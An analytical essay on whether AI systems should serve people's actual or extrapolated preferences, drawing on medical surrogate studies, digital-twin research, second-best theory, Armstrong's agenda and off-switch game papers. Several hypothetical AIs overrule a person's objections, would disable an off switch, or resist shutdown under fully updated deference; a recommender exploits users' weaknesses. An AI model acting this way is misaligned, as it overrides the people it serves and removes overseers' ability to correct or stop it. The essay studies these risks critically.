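Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos, and it earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video concern things the user may enjoy, such as genre and characters. Five concern tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five numbers for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

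probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Only the match with tastes benefits the user. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose a documentary has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.80. The user has a 43 per cent chance of finishing it, and watching it is worth 5. A serial full of cliffhangers has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.10. The user has a 78 per cent chance of finishing it, but watching it is worth −5. A recommender that has both sets of numbers and maximises completed views will choose the serial.

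Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results for 150 simulated users. When the recommender had data on both tastes and weaknesses, users finished about 77 per cent of its videos but received a reward of around −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. When a recommender always chose the video closest to their tastes, users finished only about 46 per cent but received around +3. A recommender that optimised for views and started with data only on people's tastes offered better videos at first, but its choices grew worse for users as it learned which tricks worked on them.

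No real users took part, and the harm depends on the recommender's goal as well as its knowledge. An AI whose goal was to serve people's extrapolated preferences would gain nothing from completed views. Gorman and Armstrong worry about the period before designers have given the AI the right goal. They expect designers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise those assumptions. Meanwhile, the AI may be learning people's weaknesses before it is aligned with their values. Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. It is hard to see how an AI could do this from behaviour alone, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

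### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Hospitals already ask people to estimate what someone else would want. When a patient cannot decide for themselves, doctors often turn to a relative or another representative, called a surrogate. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen if able.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described medical situations to the patients, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked which treatments they would want. The surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than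 next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a person's wishes in advance helps surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* cites a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. It also reports a median agreement of 71 per cent across studies. *I Wish I Knew* summarises research in which discussion mainly made surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know.

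Accuracy may also be high because almost everyone answers a question the same way. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates agreed with patients 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right more often than the surrogates. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is what chance would produce, was only 0.18 for this question and −0.02 in another scenario.

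A comparison by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, supports the same conclusion. They used surveys of the American public to write a rule predicting that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise no one does. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates, who knew the patients, were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. These cases were probably easier to predict than average. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. This is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, but on these figures surrogates did no better than a rule based on what most people want.

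In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their models were up to 70.6 per cent accurate and predicted these preferences better than the participants' own partners did.

Other researchers hope to do better by training a language model on one patient's own writings and records. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* supports this proposal partly by citing models that had learned to imitate particular authors' style and arguments, a task quite different from predicting medical choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed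 prototype. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such a predictor is most trustworthy when the person's records already contain relevant statements about treatment or risk. In that case, though, the model mostly retrieves what the patient has already expressed.

### Simulating particular people

Researchers have tested language models much more widely as "digital twins", which use a large amount of information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises two promising early results. Park and colleagues' twins, built from interviews and surveys, reproduced people's answers to a social survey 86 per cent as consistently as the people themselves did when they answered twice. Toubia and colleagues' twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached 71.7 per cent accuracy,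 or about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues calculated such percentages by dividing the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is fair, since nobody should expect the twin to know Nora's answer better than Nora does. But the percentages do not show how much more accurate the twin became by using information about her in particular.

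*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain. The team, which included Toubia, invited the people behind the 500-answer twins to take part in 19 new studies, and each twin answered the same questions as its human. The studies had 164 outcomes, on topics such as privacy, politics and job applications. To score accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between the two answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

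| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of extra answers from a person did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it demographic facts such as age, education and politics. The extra answers did help it predict who would score higher than whom, although the correlation remained weak. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it simulated. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people.

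Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate people in two experiments on whether a default setting changes what they choose. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. Using the unadjusted predictions made the estimated effects less precise than leaving them out. Better models or training may raise these figures. For now, an AI that extrapolated from such a twin would mostly be extrapolating from a typical person of Nora's age, education and politics.

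### No answer to score against

All these tests compare a prediction with an answer that someone gave. An extrapolated preference is one that nobody has yet expressed, so there is no answer to compare it with. Even the medical studies don't test predictions of such preferences. As Shalowitz and colleagues note, nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so researchers describe imagined situations to people who can still answer and ask what they would want.

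Earp and colleagues explain why waiting may not reveal what a patient who can't currently decide would have wanted. The patient may have left no record of their wishes and may die without regaining the ability to decide. A patient who recovers can answer, but illness may have changed what they want, so the answer may not match what they would have said before.

A model might predict every packet of cigarettes a smoker buys and still be wrong about whether he would smoke if he understood the risks. But an AI can safely make some extrapolations without an accurate model of the person, because nearly everyone shares the relevant want. For example, a friend who can never guess what Nora will order may be quite sure that she does not want poisoned orange juice.

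The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies show how hard the other cases are. They tended to give correct answers to factual questions that their humans got wrong, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. The researchers counted this as a distortion because they wanted to predict real people. A designer looking for extrapolated preferences might welcome it, since the procedure is meant to model a better-informed Nora.

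But the twins' answers also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their humans' answers did, and treated online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A better-informed person might agree with those answers, or they may come from the language model's training. Comparing a twin with its human can't show which explanation is right, because the answers would differ either way. A wrong estimate of an extrapolated preference can therefore look exactly like an improvement on the person's current view.

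In response to this kind of doubt, Earp and colleagues say that no method lets doctors know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and that doctors should compare the available methods and use the best. This is a good answer when the patient is unconscious, because someone else has to decide. It is weaker when the person can speak. Fred, for example, has asked for box A, so the estimate of what he would want has to be good enough to outweigh his request.

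### Informing people and seeing whether they agree

An AI can test some estimates of what a person would want under better conditions by creating those conditions. For example, it could record what it expects someone to want after learning a certain fact, tell them the fact, and see whether they then want it. Political scientists do something similar in deliberative polls, where they survey people before and after giving them balanced information.

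*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses this method to test whether simulated people change their minds as real people do. In deliberative polls, Americans became less hostile to the opposing party after hearing balanced arguments, but the people simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. A model can therefore describe someone's present opinions plausibly and still predict the wrong direction of change, which matters a great deal for extrapolation.

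Simulating a group adds another difficulty. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which also compares its simulation with a real deliberative poll, finds that whether simulated citizens match a population's views is separate from whether they change their minds because of each other's arguments. They may shift their opinions during a debate without influencing one another. A procedure that estimates what people would want if they had "grown up further together" must simulate that influence realistically.

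Testing on real people has its own limits. Ruth, who was choosing between the clinic and the hospital, can hear the two arguments for the first time only once, so nobody can learn what she would have thought if she had heard them in the other order. Researchers could present the arguments to two groups in different orders, but this would show the average effect of the order rather than its effect on Ruth.

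The AI may also persuade people while it informs them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants who reflected on policy questions with an AI reconsidered their views more than people in two comparison groups. The researchers acknowledge that careful thought or steering by the AI could explain this. Opinions in all three groups had moved in a similar direction by the end of the experiment, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. But the AI could have pushed different people in different directions without changing the average. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people often have no informed opinion to report. Someone with no settled view is likely to depend more on how the AI presents the facts.

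Patients could also check a prediction while they are still able to. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that a predictor draft an advance directive, a record of someone's wishes about future treatment, for the person to correct. Whatever force the document should have later, a person who has read and approved it has at least expressed the preference. But that preference may not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review suggesting that about 30 per cent of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

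Checking an estimate by informing the person and then asking what they want works best at what Yudkowsky called a short distance. A smoker can learn about the risks in an afternoon, but that will not give him the self-control that an extrapolation procedure might also assume. Nobody can give a living person a thousand years of reflection and then ask what they want. When an AI can run the test, it does not need to act on its estimate, because the informed person can say what they want. An AI that replaces someone's actual preferences would therefore mostly be relying on estimates it cannot test.

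## Replacing some preferences and leaving the rest

Replacing only one of a person's preferences with its extrapolated version can leave her worse off than if the AI had done nothing, by the standard of her extrapolated preferences as well as her actual ones. This can happen even if the designer has chosen a good extrapolation procedure and the AI has estimated its result perfectly. A designer who limits the AI to one replacement out of caution therefore can't assume that this small change will bring even a small part of the benefit.

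### Ana's hours and savings

Ana wants to work long hours and save for her old age. If she had thought about it for longer, she would want to cut her hours and spend money on travel while she is healthy. But she would not want to spend more while still working long hours, because she would have no savings and no time to enjoy what she spent.

| Outcome | Actual utility | Extrapolated utility |
|---|---|---|
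| Long hours, save | 10 | 6 |
| Short hours, save | 5 | 5 |
| Long hours, spend | 4 | 1 |
| Short hours, spend | 2 | 10 |

The AI finds that extrapolated Ana would spend, so it replaces Ana's preference for saving. It leaves her preference about hours alone, so she keeps working long hours. The combination of long hours and spending is worth 4 by her actual preferences and 1 by her extrapolated ones. If the AI had left both preferences alone, the outcome would have been worth 10 by her actual preferences and 6 by her extrapolated ones.

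The AI went wrong by treating "spend" separately from the rest of extrapolated Ana's life. For her, spending is worth 5 more than saving if she works short hours and 5 less if she works long ones, so she has no single preference about spending that the AI could copy.

A more careful AI would ask what extrapolated Ana would want if she kept working long hours. She would want to save, which Ana already does, so the AI would change nothing. As long as the rest of Ana's life stays the same, this rule can't make her worse off by the extrapolated standard, because the AI can always leave things as they are. But it doesn't help her either. If the AI considers her hours in the same way, assuming she keeps saving, it finds that long hours are worth 6 and short ones 5, so it leaves her hours alone too. It never reaches the outcome worth 10, because that requires changing her hours and her spending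 together.

### Weights and scales

The other form of partial replacement is a weighted sum of the two utilities. The AI applies it to whole outcomes, so it never gives Ana long hours and spending. That outcome scores lower than her present life on both utilities, and no weight can put it ahead. With weight w on the extrapolated utility, the two outcomes that can win are worth

long hours, save: 10(1 − w) + 6w = 10 − 4w

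short hours, spend: 2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w.

These are equal at w = 2/3. Below that weight, the AI leaves Ana's life as it is. Just above it, the AI changes both her hours and her savings, and her actual utility drops from 10 to 2. A designer who raised the weight gradually to watch for trouble would see no change before this drop.

The jump is this large because Ana has no good compromise. Working short hours and saving is worth 5 whatever the weight, so the AI never chooses it. If she could also work medium hours and spend a little, and this were worth 8 to both versions of her, the AI would choose it for any weight between 1/2 and 3/4. She would then face two smaller jumps.

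The position of the jump also depends on how the designer measures extrapolated utility. If the designer uses a scale three times larger, her present life is worth 10 + 8w and the alternative 2 + 28w, so the AI switches at w = 0.4. On a scale k times larger it switches at

w = 2 / (2 + k).

With a weight of one half, the AI therefore leaves Ana's life as it is if it uses the original scale, but drastically changes it if it uses the larger one. No fact about Ana determines which scale is right, because rescaling changes none of her preferences. She could say how much influence her extrapolated self should have, but that would be another of her actual preferences.

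### The theory of the second best

Economists faced a similar problem when they advised governments to make real markets as much like perfect ones as possible. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that this advice can fail. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) separates their mathematics from its use in economics.

Someone wants to make a quantity F, such as social welfare, as large as possible. It depends on several continuous variables, such as the amounts of different goods, and a constraint G = 0 limits how much of them all a society can have. At the best attainable point, every good i satisfies

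F_i / F_n = G_i / G_n

where n is a good chosen for comparison. F_i is the rate at which F rises with a little more of good i, and G_i is the corresponding rate for the constraint. The left side says how much of one good would make up for losing a little of the other. The right side says how much of one good society has to give up to produce a little more of the other. If the two sides differed, a small swap would improve matters.

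Now suppose that something, such as a tax that nobody can remove, keeps one pair of goods from meeting this condition. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the conditions for the other pairs, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The exceptions require F and G to be separable, which means roughly that each good contributes independently of the others.

Lipsey and Lancaster noted that their result concerns all maximisation problems, but it doesn't strictly cover Ana. She has two either-or choices, so she can't make small swaps. Her obstacle, that her hours stay long, also fixes the level of one thing, whereas the theorem is about obstacles that upset the balance between two things.

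Wiens shows that this difference matters. He imagines a society whose value is the product of its freedom, equality and security, each measured from 0 to 1, with a limit on how much of all three it can have together. The ideal has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best response is to keep freedom where it was and raise security to about 0.96. The rule for balancing freedom against security still holds, so falling short in one respect need not change everything else.

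Ana's case shares the interaction between variables that the theorem depends on. The value of spending depends on her hours, so an outcome can resemble her ideal more closely and still be worse. A life of long hours and spending has one feature in common with the life extrapolated Ana wants, and her present life has none, yet extrapolated Ana prefers the present life. The rest of the comparison with the theorem is an analogy, and the point about resemblance can be shown without calculus. Wiens quotes Amartya Sen's example of someone who prefers red wine to white but likes either better than a mixture. The theorem would apply more directly to an AI that imposed one trade-off, say between free time and income, on a person who chose exact amounts of everything. The best amounts of other things by her own standard would then usually change too.

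Even without interactions, going part of the way can be a mistake. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz imagines a feature whose ideal value is 7 when only values below 6 are possible. The best of these might be 2. Similarly, someone who likes the city, but on reflection would be happiest in the countryside, may like the suburbs between them least. Schwarz argues that getting as close as possible to the ideal is still plausible advice if people describe the options in terms of basic goods, the value of each good is independent of the others, and more of each is always better.

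The theory also applies to errors in one person's thinking. Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, argues that biases can offset one another, so correcting only some of them may do good or harm. His opening example is a friend who keeps overestimating his own abilities. Teaching the friend to be less optimistic may not help him if he has other biases.

Suppose the friend, Omar, could take a course that requires effort equivalent to a loss of 40 and would bring him a gain of 100 next year if he passed. His real chance of passing is 50 per cent, so his expected gain is 50 and he should take the course. Omar thinks his chance is 80 per cent, but he is also impatient and values anything a year away at only 60 per cent of what he should.

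| What Omar corrects | How he values the course | Does he take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 100 × 0.6 = 48 | Yes |
| His overconfidence | 0.5 × 100 × 0.6 = 30 | No |
| Both biases | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Yes |

Omar chooses correctly with both biases but incorrectly with only one. According to Besharov, even correcting every known bias has uncertain effects if others remain unknown. An AI with an incomplete model of someone would face the same uncertainty.

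### When a person's own parts disagree

So far Ana's actual preferences have been a tidy list, but most people are less unified. One part of her may want security and another adventure, and what she does depends on how they balance. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post that presents mostly Jan Kulveit's ideas, is named after his term for the difficulty this creates. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce from the same parts.

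In one of the post's examples, someone asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the person's attention, so the AI makes them care less about those things. It has carried out the request that the mechanism produced, at the expense of parts of the person that the request didn't mention. The AI did no extrapolating, so serving actual preferences can also change the balance between a person's parts.

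In another example, someone asks an AI for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The AI consults the person's parts directly and simulates years of debate between them. It concludes that the person stays with their partner only because they fear living alone, and that they really want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The AI may have given every part a fair hearing, but the person never actually had that debate.

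A designer could instead train a large model to represent the whole person, and then give every part of it more computing power. The post warns that some values are harder to compute than others, so more thinking may not strengthen them all equally. Ana's wish for security might depend only on her bank balance, while her love for her friends involves hundreds of small judgements about them. With more computing power, the part of the model representing her wish for security might quickly produce a detailed plan and override her other values in most conflicts. Her priorities would shift towards money although nobody had decided that they should.

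A theorem by Critch describes a related shift when one machine serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine never passes up a change that would help one party without hurting another, it must come to favour whichever party's beliefs best predict what it observes. If the theorem were applied to the parts of a single person, a part could lose influence because it forecast badly, however much its concerns mattered. The post calls this "somewhat cruel". It also says that asking people which preferences they endorse probably wouldn't settle the conflict, because many different combinations of preferences and endorsements could be stable. It says CEV addresses the problem but is still far from something an engineer could program.

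The post rests on a simple model and imagined cases, so it doesn't show how often any of this would happen. But it does give another reason to doubt that an AI could replace one preference without affecting the rest. Ana's wish to save may stop her from buying everything her colleagues buy. If the AI removed that wish, her taste for expensive things would influence her choices more, even though the AI hadn't changed that taste.

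### Armstrong's plan to combine everything

Armstrong had already helped prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. In 2019 he proposed a way to build one utility function from all of a person's preferences, which he called *Research Agenda v0.9*. He explained it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

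Armstrong starts from the judgements people make about situations they imagine. Someone thinking about going to the cinema may imagine the film, herself and a friend, and judge that the evening would be better if the friend came. He calls this a partial preference because it concerns only a small part of the world. The AI would gather many such judgements, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and generalise them, for instance from this film and this friend to films and company in general. It would then put them on a common scale, weight each by how strongly the person feels about it, and combine them.

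The AI would combine preferences about the world by adding them. Preferences about what sort of person to be seem more fragile, so it would combine those so as not to lose too much on any one. People's preferences about their own preferences can change these defaults. For example, many people think their long-term plans should outweigh passing urges, so the AI would give those plans more weight.

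Armstrong chose a utility function mainly because it is stable. Someone without one might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and end up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers. He expects people who gain more control over their own minds to become more consistent anyway, and would rather set the function deliberately than let their values drift.

The plan includes some extrapolation. The AI would change or remove preferences that rest on false beliefs, so the original person has no veto over the result. But Armstrong wants the result to stay close to where the person started. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating more compassionate successors. Eventually one values insects as much as people, and the next values rocks as much as people and gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each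 successor approves of the next, so Armstrong doesn't trust a procedure just because its result is consistent and self-approving.

Armstrong thinks the most obvious route to disaster is giving some preferences too much priority over others. An AI that replaced a few selected preferences could easily do that, so combining all of them at once looks safer. But combining them requires a common scale, and he said he had found no intrinsically good way to choose one. At the time, he was setting the best possible outcome to 1 and the average outcome to 0. If the designer scales both of Ana's utilities this way, the AI switches at a weight of about 0.65. If the designer sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which sounds just as reasonable, it switches at about 0.69.

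Both methods also depend on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose the list includes bankruptcy, worth 0 to actual Ana and −20 to extrapolated Ana. Neither version of Ana would choose bankruptcy, but including it lowers the averages and moves Armstrong's switch to about 0.77.

Armstrong expects small changes in choices like these to change the outcome a lot, but thinks they shouldn't much affect how good it is. He gives the example of someone torn between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI that split the weight 45 to 55 would build a very different world from one that split it evenly, but he thinks that if the even split is acceptable, the other should be too. Ana's case is less reassuring, because at the switching point both of her lives score about 7.3 on the weighted sum, but by her actual preferences one is worth 10 and the other 2. Armstrong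 would probably answer that people have many preferences, few of which are exact opposites, so a real AI could usually find a better compromise than Ana's four outcomes allow.

Generalising is riskier. Suppose extrapolated Ana pictures herself travelling, with plenty of free time, and judges that spending would be worth 5 more than saving. Long hours and saving has a value of 6, so if the AI applies her judgement to her life in general, it adds 5, gives long hours and spending a value of 11, and ranks her worst outcome as her best. The agenda links each judgement to the situation the person had in mind, so a better generalisation could avoid this mistake, but only if the AI recognised that the free time mattered.

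*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues more broadly that the agenda contains too many parts designed by hand, though its author likes it more than most proposals for value learning. In image recognition, larger models with more computing power worked better than features and rules that people could understand. The author also suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in extracting partial preferences, since the AI has to recover how the person was picturing the situation as well as what they preferred. The author distrusts using people's opinions about how to combine preferences, because people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them.

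In the interview, Armstrong responds to the point about hand-designed parts by contrasting his problem with image recognition, where researchers can compare a program's answers with the right ones. Nobody has the right answer for a person's combined preferences, so more data can't show which method is best. He says most of his rules are there to prevent disasters such as oversimplifying what people want. His reply is fair, but the same lack of answers makes it hard to test whether his own rules are good.

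One commenter on the criticism suggested that the system look for cases where reasonable generalisations conflict and ask the person about them. This would work well for Ana, because the system could ask how she would feel about spending more while still working long hours. The author replied that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about unfamiliar situations, where a powerful AI would most need their answers.

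*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges the goal itself by questioning whether maximising a utility function is the right standard for rational choice. Armstrong never presented his plan as finished. He gave it about a 10 per cent chance of working as a route to aligned AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful to other methods. He later tried the procedure on a simple imaginary agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

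### Correcting plain mistakes

The best defence of partial replacement is that helpful people do it all the time. Someone who sees a friend reach for poisoned orange juice takes the glass away without first working out what else the friend would want after long reflection. Nobody could help anyone if they had to correct either all of a person's errors or none of them.

The theory of the second best doesn't refute this, because it shows that correcting one thing may do harm, not that it usually does. Some economists even draw the opposite lesson from it. Yew-Kwang Ng argues that governments that can't reach either the ideal or the second best often do best to meet the ideal conditions one at a time. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, and has also argued that a government that knows too little to tell what would help should do nothing. The friend with the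 juice is in a better position than the government in either argument, because the friend knows enough about the one thing they are changing.

Avoiding the poison is better for the drinker whatever else they want, but spending more is better for extrapolated Ana only if she works short hours. An AI considering a single correction could therefore test whether it would still be an improvement however the person's other preferences turned out. This test is easier to pass than full separability, because the size of the improvement can vary as long as it never becomes a loss. In another of Wiens's examples, a doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines that strengthen each other. The benefit of each depends on the dose of the other, but more of either is always better up to an ounce, so a patient who can take only half of one should still take all of the other.

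Correcting a factual error is often acceptable, but not always. Suppose a man's watch is ten minutes fast, and he also believes that his train leaves ten minutes later than it does. He arrives just in time. If someone corrects his watch but not his belief about the timetable, he misses the train. The AI therefore has to consider the person's other mistaken beliefs as well as their other preferences.

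Checking every combination would soon become impossible. With ten yes-or-no matters in someone's life, a change in one would have to be tested against 2⁹, or 512, settings of the other nine. With twenty, there would be more than half a million settings. People manage because they know that most things, such as the colour of a friend's car and the poison in the juice, don't interact. An AI could use the same kind of knowledge, but where it had to estimate how a person's wants interact, it would be prone to the same errors as in estimating the wants themselves.

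Telling people about a mistake avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose Ana saves so much only because she has misread her pension statement. If the AI tells her the right figure, she can reconsider her hours and her savings together. If it moves her money from savings to spending without telling her, she will go on working long hours to earn money she no longer saves. But information is not always enough. Omar would still turn down the course if he learned his real chance of passing but remained as impatient as he is now.

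## What the AI does when the person objects

If Ana found out that the AI had moved her savings, she would probably tell it to stop. Whether it stopped would depend on whether it served her actual preferences or her extrapolated ones, because her objection is strong evidence of what she wants now but much weaker evidence of what she would want on reflection.

### One objection and two targets

Suppose the AI is about to spend some of Ana's savings on a long trip for her, and is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. The trip is worth 10 to her if the AI is right and −10 if it is wrong, so booking it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while dropping the plan is worth 0. Just before the AI pays, Ana objects.

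Suppose first that the AI serves actual preferences. People seldom object to something they want, though they may do so if they mishear a question or answer in haste. Say they object 5 per cent of the time when they want the action and 90 per cent of the time when they don't. Out of 1,000 plans like this one, people want 900 and object to 45 of them. They don't want the other 100 and object to 90 of those. People therefore want only 45 of the 135 plans they object to, or 33 per cent. After an objection, booking the trip has an expected value of about −3.3, so the AI cancels it.

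An AI that serves extrapolated preferences may also start out 90 per cent sure that Ana would approve of the trip if she had thought about it for longer. People often object to things they would approve of on reflection, which is part of the reason for extrapolating. If they object to 60 per cent of good plans, they object to 540 of the 900 good plans and, as before, to 90 of the 100 bad ones. Of these 630 objections, 86 per cent concern good plans. Even after Ana objects, the trip has an expected value of about 7.1, so the AI books it.

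The second AI has taken Ana's objection into account, and by its own standard it would be wrong to stop. If a good plan would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, the AI stops only when its confidence that the plan is good falls below one half. An objection can lower that confidence from 90 per cent to below half only if people are more than nine times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one. People object to 90 per cent of bad plans, so the AI will overrule them whenever it estimates that they object to more than 10 per cent of good ones.

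If Ana kept objecting and the AI counted each objection as fresh evidence, the sixth would bring its confidence below one half. But her sixth objection probably has the same cause as her first, so the AI has good reason to give it little weight. Higher stakes would help her more than repeated objections. If she stood to lose more than 60 from a bad trip, a single objection would be enough to stop the AI, provided it recognised how bad the trip could be.

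The result depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure, which nobody can measure without knowing what the people who objected would have thought on reflection. If the true figure is 5 per cent, two out of three people the AI overrules are right. Their complaints would match the ones the AI expected from people who had not yet reflected.

### The off-switch game

Researchers have studied a similar choice in assistance games, which are formal models of a machine that serves a person's goal while uncertain what that goal is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

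If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, letting her decide is never worse for the robot's goal than acting at once. Ana would allow the trip only in the 90 per cent of cases where it was good for her, so letting her decide is worth 9 instead of 8. The robot gains from her decision because it is uncertain about the trip's value. If it knew the value exactly, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if it also thought Ana might choose badly, it would do better to bypass her.

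The two AIs in the example correspond to two views of how often she chooses badly.

| How Ana responds | Objects to a good trip | Objects to a bad trip | Value if she decides | Value if the AI books at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 100% | 9 | 8 |
| As the first AI expects | 5% | 90% | 8.45 | 8 |
| As the second AI expects | 60% | 90% | 3.5 | 8 |

The first AI prefers to let Ana decide. The second would lose 4.5 by doing so, because she would cancel many trips that are good by its target. It would disable the off switch if it could do so without penalty. It might still ask her without being bound by her answer, but neither answer would change its decision.

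Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the gain from letting the person decide. If the robot's belief about the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions track the action's value closely. The second is the loss from her overrides if she pressed the switch at random. Moving from actual to extrapolated preferences tends to shrink the first term, because her decisions track the extrapolated preferences less closely. It can also enlarge the second, because the robot expects her to override it more often.

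A designer cannot fix this just by making the robot very uncertain, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Letting people decide isn't always right either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain of the goal and knows the person is irrational has less reason to let the person switch it off. An AI that extrapolates from an adult's preferences risks treating her like the toddler and denying her the off switch.

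*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine playing an assistance game will respect requests to shut down if four conditions hold. One is that people never make such a request when carrying on would be better for them. Careful people may come close to meeting this condition if "better" is judged by their actual preferences. But a designer who judges it by extrapolated preferences has already assumed that people don't meet the condition.

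### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a robot that makes the best use of the evidence in her orders does better for her than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

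The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations where people's preferences depended on ten features of each action, the researchers also tested robots whose models had too few features or too many. A robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. If Ana refuses to travel because she wants to be near her sick father, and the AI's model leaves him out, her refusal will look like a mistake about money or leisure.

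Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own inference would have led it to do the same. With the simple inference method they used, a robot with a good model should nearly always agree with a person's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests a flawed model, and the robot keeps obeying. An extrapolating AI would struggle to use this test because it expects to disagree with people often even when its model is right. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

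### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's goal only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers to a person because it expects to learn from her. Once it has learned everything it can, or everything worth learning, it no longer has a reason to defer. It can also predict that this will happen, and may resist being switched off before then so that it can reach that point.

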